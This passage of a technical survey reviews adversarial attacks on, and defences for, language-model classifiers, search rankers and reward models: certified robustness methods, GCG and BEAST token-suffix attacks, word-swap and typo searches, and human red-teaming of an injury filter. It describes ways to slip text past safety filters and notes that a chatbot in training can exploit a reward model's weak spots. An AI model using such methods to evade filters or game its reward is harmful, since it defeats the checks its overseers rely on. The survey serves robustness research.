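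On IMDB, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of reviews with BERT and 81.16% with a CNN, compared with 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' method. On Amazon reviews with five possible ratings, certified accuracy was only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for interval bounds. Increasing the sets of related words from 20 to 1,000 words each lowered the CNN's accuracy on unedited reviews from 88.47% to 67.54%. Its certified accuracy barely changed, from 65.58% to 65.13%, so nearly every correct answer had a certificate with the larger sets.

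Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hide random words in each copy of a text instead of exchanging them. With their method, RanMASK, the defender doesn't need to know which substitutes an attacker will use. A replaced word can affect a copy's vote only if it is visible in that copy. Suppose a 40-word news item has 36 words hidden in each copy, and the attacker changes five words. All five are hidden in 57% of the copies, so at most 43% of the votes can change. In the simplest version of the argument, the correct category is therefore guaranteed to keep a majority if it starts with more than 93% of the votes.

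With RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of AG News items against any change to five words, and more than half of the short reviews in SST-2 against any change to two. Hiding more words strengthens the guarantee but lowers accuracy. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's accuracy on AG News as 96.2% with 40% of words hidden, which certifies the median text against one changed word, and 91.1% with 90% hidden, which certifies it against five. *RobustMask* (2025) extends the idea to models that rank search results.

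### Growth bounds

Two recent papers limit how steeply a network's output can change. The first, Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, uses a growth bound matrix (GBM). Let F_i be one of the network's outputs and x_j one of the numbers in the embeddings. The entry M_ij is a value that the slope of F_i with respect to x_j never exceeds, whatever the input:

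$$\left| \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x) \right| \le M_{ij} \quad \text{for all } x .$$

HotFlip uses the gradient at one text to estimate what a swap will do. A limit on the gradient everywhere gives a guaranteed maximum instead. If a swap changes the embeddings by δ, then

$$| F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x) | \le \sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j| .$$

Replacing "good" with "decent" in the toy example changes the two coordinates by 0.2 and −0.2. If the slopes are at most 2 and 1, the output changes by at most 0.6. During training, Bouri and Saoud add the sum of the entries of M to the loss as a penalty, which makes the network's output less sensitive to small changes.

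The second paper, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, adds a penalty on curvature. Its tensor T holds limits on the second derivatives, and the bound becomes

$$| F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x) | \le \sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk} |\delta_j| |\delta_k| .$$

The new formula adds a term to a limit that was already valid, so for the same M the new limit is never tighter. In the toy example, if every entry of T is 1, the limit rises from 0.6 to 0.68. Any benefit, including the "tighter certified robustness" claimed in the abstract, must therefore come from the smoother networks that the extra penalty produces.

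Both papers tested CNNs and BiLSTMs (LSTMs that read the text in both directions) on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics. They used three word-swap attacks: PWWS, GeneticAttack and PSO. Each cell below gives accuracy on unedited texts, then the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks. ASCC is the method from the previous section that trains on blends of synonyms.

| Training | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BiLSTM | Yahoo, CNN | Yahoo, BiLSTM |
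|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.7% → 0.6% | 89.1% → 0.2% | 72.6% → 4.9% | 74.7% → 6.5% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% → 75.9% | 77.6% → 67.5% | 63.1% → 54.8% | 54.3% → 47.0% |
| ASCC | 84.8% → 74.0% | 84.3% → 74.2% | 69.0% → 58.4% | 70.7% → 61.7% |
| GBM | 90.2% → 76.3% | 89.6% → 76.8% | 72.8% → 66.1% | 73.0% → 67.0% |
| S-GBT, as published | 79.4% → 80.3% | 88.4% → 85.6% | 63.3% → 88.6% | 66.4% → 87.5% |
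| S-GBT, share of all texts | 79.4% → 64% | 88.4% → 76% | 63.3% → 56% | 66.4% → 58% |

In three of the four published S-GBT results, accuracy seems to rise under attack. This is because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the model had already classified correctly, and reported the share it still classified correctly afterwards. The GBM paper describes using a random sample of test texts, and the S-GBT paper copies GBM's figures without adjusting them. The last row multiplies each S-GBT figure by the model's accuracy on unedited texts, which makes the S-GBT and GBM figures roughly comparable. After this adjustment, S-GBT does worse than GBM under all three attacks on both models and both datasets. Its headline gain of 23.4 points, for the CNN on Yahoo under PSO, becomes a loss of about 10 points.

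GBM's own results look strong. It beat the best rival under all three attacks on both models and both datasets, by 0.4 to 8.8 points, without losing accuracy on unedited reviews. A training pass over IMDB with a BiLSTM took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds. Bouri and Saoud also tried GBM on S4, a newer kind of network that reads text in sequence. Its accuracy on IMDB was 49.4% under PWWS, 42.6% under PSO and 52.6% under TextFooler. BERT with GBM was 90.6% accurate under TextFooler, compared with 10.3% for an undefended model.

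But none of these figures is a certified accuracy. Bouri and Saoud call 84.3% on IMDB "certified robust accuracy", but it is the accuracy that remained after the PSO attack. Neither paper reports the share of texts for which its bounds prove that word substitutions can't change the label. Such a proof would need more work for the BiLSTM, because the matrix covers only the last step in each reading direction and doesn't limit how much the effect of changing an early word can grow before that step. In the BERT experiments, the bound covers only the layers after BERT's embeddings, so swapping one word could change the embeddings of the whole sentence by an unknown amount before the bound applies.

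GBM comes without a proof, so its scores are upper bounds on its robustness, as they are for any other unproven defence. A network trained to react weakly to changes in its input also gives a query-based attack less information, which is why overconfident models appeared robust in the experiments by Raina and colleagues. Neither paper reports an attack that corrects for this, such as one on rescaled confidences.

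### Character edits and larger models

Misspellings are harder to certify because an attacker can insert or delete characters as well as replace them. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) handles replacements only. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, cover all three. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. If the classifier's lead for the correct category can change by at most G per edit, the number of edits it is certain to withstand is

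$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{lead}}{G} \right\rfloor ,$$

rounded down. A lead of 2.5 with G = 1 gives a certificate for two edits. The researchers find G by multiplying together a limit for each layer, and they scale the layers during training so that the product is at most 1.

A single character edit can produce at most 85,686 versions of a news item in the AG News test, few enough to check them all and measure how many robust items go uncertified. The classifier labeled 74.80% of unedited items correctly, and the full check showed that 62.07% stayed correct under every single edit. The certificates covered 38.80% of all items, or about five-eighths of those the full check found robust. Certification took about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for the full check. For two edits, certified accuracy fell to 13.93%, while accuracy under a strong attack was 46.47%.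 Certification worked much better on long fake-news articles, 75.33% of which had certificates for two edits.

Two edits is still few compared with the ten or so characters that an attack at HotFlip's average rate would change in a typical 240-character AG News item. The classifiers were also very simple, with one convolutional layer and no distinction between upper and lower case. On SST-2, the same kind of network reached 86% to 89% accuracy with ordinary training, but less than 70% when trained to be certifiable.

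Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that their method does not extend to transformers because a transformer's output can change without limit relative to the change in its input, so there is no finite G. Tokenizers are another obstacle, since changing one character can alter how they split a whole word. Voting methods avoid both problems. *CERT-ED* (2024) uses voting to give certificates that cover insertions, deletions and replacements together. Replacements are the worst case in its bound, so a certificate for *n* replacements also covers any mix of *n* edits.

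For large language models, the main obstacle is the amount of computation. If each answer takes one second, 5,000 answers generated one after another take 83 minutes. *CluCERT* (2025) proposes reducing this by clustering and filtering the variants before the vote. It computes the guarantee on the filtered input, so the protection also depends on how the filter handles an attacker's edits.

### A list of substitutes and the meaning of a text

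Every certificate covers a set of edits defined in advance. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight substitutes per word, taken from its nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors built to keep antonyms apart, and used a language model to remove those that fit the sentence badly. They adapted this list from GeneticAttack, whose edits readers rated poorly for preserving meaning, but they forbade repeated swaps of the same word because these can gradually change its meaning. When they followed such chains in their own data, linking each word to its neighbours, then to the neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

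A certificate proves that a classifier's prediction will stay the same under every permitted edit. If one of those edits reverses the meaning of a correctly classified review, the classifier will therefore get the reversed review wrong. RanMASK's certificates for SST-2 cover replacing any two words with any others, including "good" with "bad", which can reverse a short review that depends on that word. The problem is smaller for news items, where changing five words seldom alters the topic.

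Gaps in the list cause the opposite problem. Ye and colleagues used SAFER to certify BERT on 87.35% of IMDB reviews, but Bouri and Saoud list an accuracy of 9.5% for SAFER with BERT on the same dataset under TextFooler. Both figures could be correct. SAFER's list requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between a word and its substitute, while TextFooler accepts 0.5, so most of TextFooler's swaps may fall outside the guarantee. The two versions of SAFER may also have differed.

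RanMASK's certificate does not depend on a list of allowed substitutions, but it covers only a limited number of changed words, and an attacker can change more. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that RanMASK's accuracy on AG News fell to 19.8% under MAYA, an attack that both swaps words and rephrases parts of sentences. To certify a classifier against paraphrases, researchers would first need a rule that generates all paraphrases of a text and nothing else.

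## Experiments across model sizes

Larger language models are generally better at most tasks, so larger classifiers might also resist adversarial edits without special effort. BERT, the usual target in these experiments, has only about 110 million parameters. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers ranging from one-fifteenth of BERT's size to more than 100 times its size.

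The researchers built most of their classifiers from Pythia, a family of ten language models trained the same way on the same 300 billion tokens, so differences between them should come mainly from size. They replaced each model's last layer with one that chooses between two categories, then trained the model on 20,000 labelled texts. The resulting classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Both families predate 2025, and the largest of these models is small by current standards.

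The experiments used six tasks. Spam and IMDB (film reviews) are standard. In Helpful and Harmless, the classifier picks the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot conversations. In PasswordMatch, it decides whether two passwords are the same, and in WordLength, it decides which of two words is longer.

### An attack that adds ten tokens

The main attack was GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which adds ten tokens to the end of the text and improves them step by step. At each step it uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist 256 replacements for each token, tries 128 of these swaps on the classifier, and keeps the best. In one example, it made a classifier mislabel a legitimate email about a failed download by adding words that included "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched".

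This attack adds text instead of rewording it. Because the original words all remain, the correct label is less likely to change than with a synonym swap. But any reader would notice the addition, so the attack suits a spammer better than someone forging a letter from a bank.

For PasswordMatch and WordLength, the instructions tell the model to ignore anything after the second password or word, so text added there cannot change the correct label. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample of attacked texts by hand, but they do not give the sample size, and one of their printed examples is debatable. BEAST, a second attack that works without gradients, added "Talk to me seriously. They say you're too moronic" after the conversation labelled more harmless. A reader who took the insult as part of that conversation could reasonably change the label.

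Software may not detect such additions as easily as people do. The researchers measured perplexity in a sliding window of ten tokens on 21 texts before and after a BEAST attack. The highest perplexity in any window rose in only two texts, because ordinary emails and chats already contained stretches that were just as improbable. The researchers did not report this test for GCG, whose additions usually look stranger.

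### Larger models were not reliably harder to fool

Ten steps of GCG fooled the smallest Pythia classifier on almost all the film reviews it had originally classified correctly, and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on Spam, going from 124 million parameters to 6.7 billion made the classifier easier to fool, and on WordLength, size made no clear difference. Gleave (2024), one of the researchers, called the effect of size alone "a mess" in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*

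The results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed. Larger models did somewhat better on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and Helpful showed no clear trend. Howe and colleagues suggest that size mattered less here than in Pythia because the Qwen2.5 models cover a narrower range of sizes and because much of their training text came from larger models.

Improved accuracy doesn't explain which tasks became more robust with model size. On WordLength, accuracy on unedited texts rose from 87.6% for the smallest Pythia model to 96.0% for the largest, but robustness did not improve. On Spam, accuracy was at least 98% for both the smallest and largest models, but the classifiers were still vulnerable to the attack.

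The figure of less than 20% on film reviews also depends on stopping the attack after ten steps. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that longer attacks pushed success rates close to 100%, which would have hidden any effect of size. The researchers therefore used ten steps on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch, and two on the other tasks. The resulting rates are useful for comparing models on one task, but not for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve.

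### How success grows with the attacker's computation

A more informative comparison varies the length of the attack. Let p be the attack success rate and C the computation spent on each text, as a share of the computation used to pretrain the model (its initial training on general text). The results roughly followed a straight line when the researchers plotted the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of C:

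$$\log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p} = a \log_{10} C + b .$$

Each doubling of C multiplies the odds of success by 2ᵃ. If the success rate is 10%, doubling C raises it to about 18% when a is 1 and about 14% when a is 0.5. Measuring C as a share of pretraining computation makes the Pythia models easy to compare. The computation needed for an attack step and for pretraining both grow in proportion to the model's size, so the same share allows the same number of steps against any of them.

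Howe and colleagues then fitted a trend to see how *a* changes with model size. A negative number in the table means that attackers gain less from extra computation against larger models. R² is the share of the variation in *a* that the trend accounts for.

| Task (GCG on Pythia) | Change in a for a tenfold larger model | R² |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −0.42 | 0.78 |
| Helpful | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| Harmless | −0.24 | 0.18 |
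| Spam | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| PasswordMatch | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| WordLength | +0.07 | 0.02 |

Only IMDB and Helpful show a clear trend. On IMDB, *a* falls by about 1.3 from the smallest model to the largest, so doubling the computation multiplies the attacker's odds by about 2.5 times as much against the smallest model as against the largest. On Spam, BEAST showed the opposite trend in both families. For each tenfold increase in model size, *a* rose by 0.14 in Pythia and 0.25 in Qwen2.5. Both fits are loose (R² of 0.25 and 0.32), and the Qwen2.5 fit uses only five models.

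The attack success rate rises smoothly with the attacker's computation, and this is much better established than any effect of model size. A classifier that resists a short attack is likely to fail more often under a longer one, so a test that reports only one attack length can make the classifier look safer than it is.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

The researchers also trained the classifiers to resist the attack. In each round of training, they attacked 200 texts with GCG, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the ordinary training data. They lengthened the attack from 8 steps to 64 as training went on, because an attack with a fixed number of steps soon stopped causing errors.

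In the 2024 version, before adversarial training, a 12-step attack fooled all but one of the Spam classifiers on more than half of the texts. After five rounds of training, it succeeded on fewer than 10% of texts against every model, and on 1% or fewer against the three largest. In another comparison, adversarial training that used less than 2% of pretraining computation cut the attack success rate from 95% to 2%. On IMDB, going from the smallest to the largest Pythia model reduced the success rate by less and took far more computation.

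Training against GCG did not lower accuracy on unedited texts, whereas training on TextGrad's word swaps had almost tripled BERT's error rate. This fits the explanation that wrong labels caused the increase in errors with TextGrad. A model can learn to ignore the ten stray tokens from GCG without ignoring the words that determine the label.

Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each example took more computation to process. A small model would therefore suit a developer with limited computation, provided it is accurate enough for the task.

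The researchers also tested the protection against attacks that differed from the one used in training. At every size, models trained against 64 steps of GCG resisted 128 steps better than models without this training. To check whether the models had merely learned to ignore the end of the text, the researchers inserted the attack's ten tokens nine-tenths of the way through instead. Larger Pythia models kept improving against this version as training continued, but the smallest stopped improving on Spam and got worse on IMDB. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model kept its protection against this version on Spam, but it did not on Harmless.

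Training on random tokens gave little protection against GCG. Across two tasks, the attack's success rate fell below 50% for only one model. Random tokens are a much weaker attack than GCG and also a different kind of attack, so this result doesn't show which difference explains the poor protection.

All these variations add a block of tokens. A model can learn to ignore such a block and still be vulnerable to synonyms or misspellings, so the results don't show that larger models would generalise better to rewording.

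### Spending on attack and defence

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation needed to attack each text with a 2% success rate (A) against the computation spent on adversarial training (D). Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means that

$$A = c \, D^{s} ,$$

where s is the slope and c sets the height of the line. If s is 1, a defender who doubles D forces the attacker to double A. If s is 0.5, the defender has to quadruple D to have the same effect. Whenever s is below 1, the attack succeeds more often if both sides double their spending.

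In the 2025 version, the slope was below 1 for every model size studied. The researchers show the lines next to a reference line with a slope of 1 but give no numerical values, so the size of the attacker's advantage is hard to judge. In the 2024 version, which used a 5% success rate, they judged the two sides roughly even for the smaller models on Spam, with attackers ahead on IMDB.

They nevertheless see a possible long-run advantage for defenders. The lines on the plot are higher for larger models, which means an attacker needs a larger share of pretraining computation to overcome the same relative amount of adversarial training. If this trend continues, they argue, large enough adversarially trained models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.

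That forecast depends on c increasing with model size, because further training at a fixed size only moves the model along a line that favours the attacker. It also assumes the slope does not get worse, but in the 2024 version, size had little effect on the slope for IMDB and may have lowered it for Spam. The Spam plot stops at 6.7 billion parameters and the IMDB plot at 2.6 billion, so the forecast extends well beyond the data. Finally, it assumes attackers will keep using GCG, and a more efficient search would lower all the lines.

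The comparison is between the computation needed for one attack and that needed for a defence the developer trains once. Gleave says that defence takes orders of magnitude more computation than attack. By the study's formulas, a 128-step attack on a 300-token text takes about six millionths of the computation used to pretrain a Pythia model. Adversarial training with 0.5% of pretraining computation, one of the amounts tested, takes about 900 times as much as the attack. An attacker who needs to get only one message past a filter has a large advantage, but one who attacks 900 messages separately would use about as much computation as the defender. The attacker would need much less if one set of added tokens worked on many messages.

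### Word swaps and prompted classifiers

There is less evidence on whether size protects against rewording. In Hou and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, HotFlip did much worse against two bigger relatives of BERT than against BERT, but greedy search with the same candidate words worked about equally well against all three. The gradient estimate was less useful on the bigger models, but damaging edits still existed. The three models differ in more than size, so these results cannot establish a trend, but they show how a weak attack could make bigger models seem more robust.

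Howe and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Yang and colleagues attacked language models of different sizes by substituting words. Robustness did not improve consistently with size, but some of the edits damaged the texts so badly that the correct label was unclear.

Most of the largest language models classify by following an instruction instead of being trained on the task, and this difference can affect robustness more than size does. In Liang and colleagues' PivotAttack experiments, the same small Qwen2.5 model was much easier to fool on Yelp reviews and Yahoo questions when it followed an instruction than when it had been trained on the task. A developer who replaces a small trained classifier with a much larger prompted model changes both factors, and losing the task training could cancel out any robustness gained from size.

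AdvGLUE, the ready-made collection of attacked texts, is a poor test of whether newer models are more robust than BERT. Most of its texts were selected for fooling BERT and RoBERTa, so a newer model could score much higher without being more robust. The collection has also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen some of its texts in training. A fair comparison would run a new attack on each model, with the same edit budget and the same human check of the labels.

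### More reasoning before answering

Many newer language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another way to use computation for robustness. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* by letting OpenAI's o1 models reason for longer, with no adversarial training for the tasks.

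Their only classification test used images. They gave a version of o1 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, along with a list of categories. Longer reasoning made the model more accurate on both the altered and the unaltered pictures, so part of the gain may reflect better image recognition in general. Nobody had optimised the pictures against o1, so this was a transfer attack, and a white-box attack on o1 could have done more damage.

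The text experiments covered other tasks, but they suggest where reasoning might help a classifier. When a question had one clear answer, such as an arithmetic problem with a misleading message inserted, attacks often almost entirely stopped working as reasoning time increased. When the model had to decide whether a request broke a loosely worded policy, attackers could keep finding phrasings that arguably complied, and longer reasoning gave little protection. By analogy, reasoning should help more with an obvious insult disguised by misspellings than with a comment that people disagree about.

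Later work suggests that developers should not rely on reasoning alone. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training. If so, a developer would need both the training and the reasoning. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* that most of the nine reasoning models they tested withstood misleading follow-up messages better than ordinary models did, though all had weaknesses. They tested pressure over a conversation, which is a different problem from edits to a text.

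Longer reasoning can also make a model less robust if the attacker can read it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller open models became more robust with longer reasoning when it was hidden, but consistently less robust when attackers had access to it. A moderation service that publishes its full reasoning to explain its decisions could therefore make itself easier to attack.

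## Experiments on models that score text for other systems

Some language models give a text a score instead of a category, and other software often acts on that score without a person checking it. A search engine puts the highest-scoring passages first, so an edit that lifts a spam page also pushes better pages down. A filter blocks texts whose scores cross a threshold, so anything it misses reaches the reader. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, a reward model scores the chatbot's answers and training adjusts the chatbot to raise those scores. If some bad answers score well, the chatbot tends to learn to write them, which in effect is an unintended attack on the reward model.

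In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran the same attacks on three kinds of scorer. A dense retriever turns a query and each passage into vectors and ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to the query, which is fast enough for millions of passages. A reranker reads the query together with one passage at a time and re-sorts the retriever's best results. A reward model scores an answer to a prompt.

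Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big( r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) \big) .$$

Here r is the score, x is the prompt, y_w is the answer people chose and y_l is the one they rejected. The function σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, the model assigns an 88% probability to people preferring the chosen answer. A reward model is therefore a binary classifier of answer pairs, and an attacker can make it misclassify this pair by editing the rejected answer until it scores above 3.

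An edited answer therefore does not have to keep its meaning, as long as it should still lose the comparison, and an irrelevant passage only has to stay irrelevant to the query. As with spam, the edits can be noticeable to readers. *SentAttack* (2026), an attack on retrievers, only requires that the system retrieve the planted document and that the text serve its purpose.

### One added word in a search result

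In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to raise a document's rank by adding a single word. They chose the word whose vector was closest to the average of the query's word vectors. They then used the gradient to find the 20 positions in the document with the most influence on its ranking, tried the word at each one, and kept the best.

On one set of queries, this raised the document's rank in 91.0% of attempts against a BERT reranker and 65.2% against a reranker built on T5, another Google language model. The average gain was 12 to 13 places in a list of 100. Putting the word at the start of the document, which needs no access to the model, raised the rank in 57% of attempts against both. These rates count any rise, even of one place, and Karmakar and colleagues did not measure how often adding a random word would raise the rank, so the average gain is better evidence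 that the attack works than the success rate is.

### Three scorers and up to 512 edit steps

Tamber and colleagues set a harder test for search, in which the edited passage had to come first. For reward models, they took 100 prompts, each with one chosen and three rejected answers, and edited the rejected answers until one outscored the chosen one. They used three kinds of edit:

- typos, including repeated, deleted and swapped words
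- token swaps proposed by HotFlip's gradient estimate
- word or token swaps proposed by a masked language model

A beam search tried 256 edited versions at each step, for up to 512 steps. Two other attacks inserted text. One inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeded if the score rose at all. The other inserted the query itself into an irrelevant passage and succeeded if that passage ranked first.

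They also trained the scorers to resist, using a form of adversarial training suited to scores. For a text x and an edited version x′, the training loss includes the penalty

$$w \, \max\big(0, \; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2 ,$$

where s is the score and w sets the strength of the training. An edit that raises the score from 1.0 to 1.5 costs 0.25w, and one that lowers it costs nothing. The combined method used typos, gradient-guided swaps and inserted text, plus noise in the embeddings. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training, at medium strength.

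| Attack | Retriever (BERT) | Reranker (Qwen3 0.6B) | Reward model (Llama 3.2 3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 99.7% → 93.5% | 94.2% → 80.8% | 93.3% → 62.7% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 100% → 100% | 97.9% → 94.5% | 95.3% → 64.7% |
| Masked-model swaps | 100% → 100% | 93.8% → 92.4% | 99.3% → 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 31.2% → 10.4% | 21.1% → 0.3% | 2.3% → 0.03% |
| Inserted query | 4.3% → 1.3% | 3.1% → 0.03% | |

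Training helped the reward model most, but barely reduced the success of masked-model swaps, which need only the model's scores.

The number of edit steps shows an improvement that is not visible in the success rates. The next table gives the average number of steps for attacks on reward models trained in different ways, counting each failed attack as 512 steps.

| Training | Typos | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps |
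|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98 | 94 | 49 |
| Typos | 256 | 176 | 71 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 226 | 258 | 76 |
| Embedding noise | 148 | 123 | 66 |
| Inserted sentences | 163 | 142 | 74 |
| Paraphrases | 128 | 118 | 61 |
| Combined | 276 | 272 | 83 |

Among successful attacks, gradient-guided ones took about 73 steps against the standard model and 141 against the combined one. Masked-model attacks took about 45 and 70 steps, respectively.

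None of this reduced ordinary accuracy much. The combined reward model averaged 62.9% on two preference tests, compared with 63.3% for the standard one. Against the three kinds of edit, stronger training seems to matter more than variety. A reward model trained only on gradient-guided swaps, but at high strength, cut the success rates to 30.3% for typos, 42.0% for gradient-guided swaps and 89.7% for masked-model swaps. Its rates were all lower than those of the combined model at medium strength, and its accuracy averaged 62.8%.

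Larger models were not reliably more robust here either. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, trained on 26 million preference pairs, gradient-guided swaps succeeded 86.3% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter model, 68.3% against the 3-billion one and 88.0% against the 8-billion one. The 3-billion model starts from the same Llama model as the reward models in the tables and, as far as Tamber and colleagues know, had no adversarial training. It was still about as robust as their combined model, so a larger amount of ordinary data may sometimes help as much as training on attacks.

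### What hundreds of edits do to a text

Tamber and colleagues skipped the checks on meaning, grammar and similarity that synonym attacks usually apply to each edited text. They assumed that an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer would stay bad however it was edited. The assumption is reasonable for typos and gradient-guided swaps, because these mostly turned the text into nonsense, and a reward model that scores nonsense above a good answer is clearly wrong.

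Masked-model swaps produce more readable text, but it is less safe to assume that the edited text deserves the same score as the original. In one printed example, the query asked whether caffeine is a narcotic and the irrelevant passage was about trees. After 113 swaps, the passage discussed craving coffee and reduced muscle stimulation, which was related to the query but still didn't answer it. In another, the rejected answer gave instructions for building a generator of racial slurs. After 195 swaps, its last part warned that sharing such content was dangerous and that generating it was illegal. The answer still deserved a lower score than a refusal because the first five steps of the instructions remained, but the warning justified a somewhat higher score than before.

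Some of the 97.0% success rate may therefore come from edits that improved the answers. To measure how much, people would need to compare the edited answers with the chosen ones.

### Why small budgets made models look safe

The 512-step limit is unusually high, and Tamber and colleagues justify it by repeating one test with a smaller search. They used typos to attack two retrievers, one with standard training and one trained on typos at high strength.

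| Search | Standard retriever | Retriever trained on typos |
|---|---|---|
| 128 steps, 64 versions per step | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 512 steps, 256 versions per step | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Training appears to stop nearly nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked when tested with the smaller search, but it stops only about one in five with the larger one. Training had mainly made the attacks longer. In the larger search, a successful attack on the trained retriever took about 190 steps on average, so a search limited to 128 steps ended before most of them could succeed. The classifiers in the previous section also failed more often as attacks grew longer.

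This comparison covers only retrievers, but the reward models would probably show the same effect, since training also raised their averages from under 100 steps to well over 200 for typos and gradient-guided swaps. A low success rate under a small budget is still useful if real attackers face the same limit. A spammer who must keep a page readable cannot make 190 typos in it, but a model being trained on a reward model's scores has no such limit.

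### Rewording without a search

Reward models also make mistakes when nobody searches for their weak points. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 fixed changes to RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. The changes included paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. Most applied equally to both answers, so the better one should still have scored higher.

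All ten of the leading reward models tested lost accuracy, and some changes pushed models below the 50% expected from guessing. In the maths questions, the right answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which suggests that it had partly learned to reward the box. Seven of the models output a score directly, and the most accurate of these lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

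To make a reward model steadier, Wu and colleagues trained it to give an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha \big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2 ,$$

where s is the score given by people and α sets the weight of the second term. On ordinary chat questions, accuracy after the changes rose from 78.3% to 82.6%, while accuracy on the original questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. On safety questions, accuracy fell on both. They then had a chatbot write 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, or trained the chatbot on answers chosen this way. Another language model preferred the results from the steadier reward model in up to 59% of cases.

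Paraphrase training helped much less in the experiments by Tamber and colleagues, reducing the success rate of gradient-guided swaps only from 95.3% to 94.0%. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues used fixed changes and expected that attacks fitted to a particular model would do more damage.

Newer reward models still have such problems. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the scorer, and found severe failures on some of the 13 kinds of exploit. Its remedy, which needs no retraining, is to find the directions that the exploits share in the model's internal representation and remove them from the final layer, which computes the score.

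### A filter attacked by people

In an older experiment, human attackers replaced the automatic search, and people checked every successful edit. For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a filter for a story-writing model. The model added one sentence to a three-sentence passage, and the filter, a DeBERTa classifier with 304 million parameters, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers treated each missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

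Contractors were hired to write passages that described an injury but that the filter would score as safe. Some of them had a tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients. Clicking on a word brought up replacements from a masked language model, sorted by how far each would lower the injury score. The contractors could also rewrite the text freely. Two other people then labelled each result, and a third settled disagreements.

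The researchers trained the filter on 1,492 examples written without the tool, 12,514 machine paraphrases of such examples, and 4,904 examples written with the tool. The table shows the average time a contractor needed to find one new failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Before training on attacks | After training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
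| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Training doubled the time needed to find a failure, but one person could still find one in under half an hour. The times also depend on who is attacking. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a character who had died before the continuation began. The researchers used different tactics with the same tool and found failures that described injuries directly.

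In a test set of about 100,000 ordinary passages, 2,447 of them injurious, the filter missed two injurious passages before training on attacks and two afterwards. It missed so few because its threshold was very strict. It blocked any passage it scored above about a 0.2% chance of injury, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. Two misses are too few to show whether training changed the failure rate on ordinary text, but the attack times did show a difference.

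Small edits can also fool the safety filters around chat models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes one such edit, which inserts characters into a harmful word to split it into unfamiliar tokens.

### When the attacker is a model in training

A model in training normally gets only scores from the reward model, so its position is that of a black-box attacker with a very large number of queries. In one common method, it writes a group of answers to each prompt, and answer i receives the advantage

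$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} ,$$

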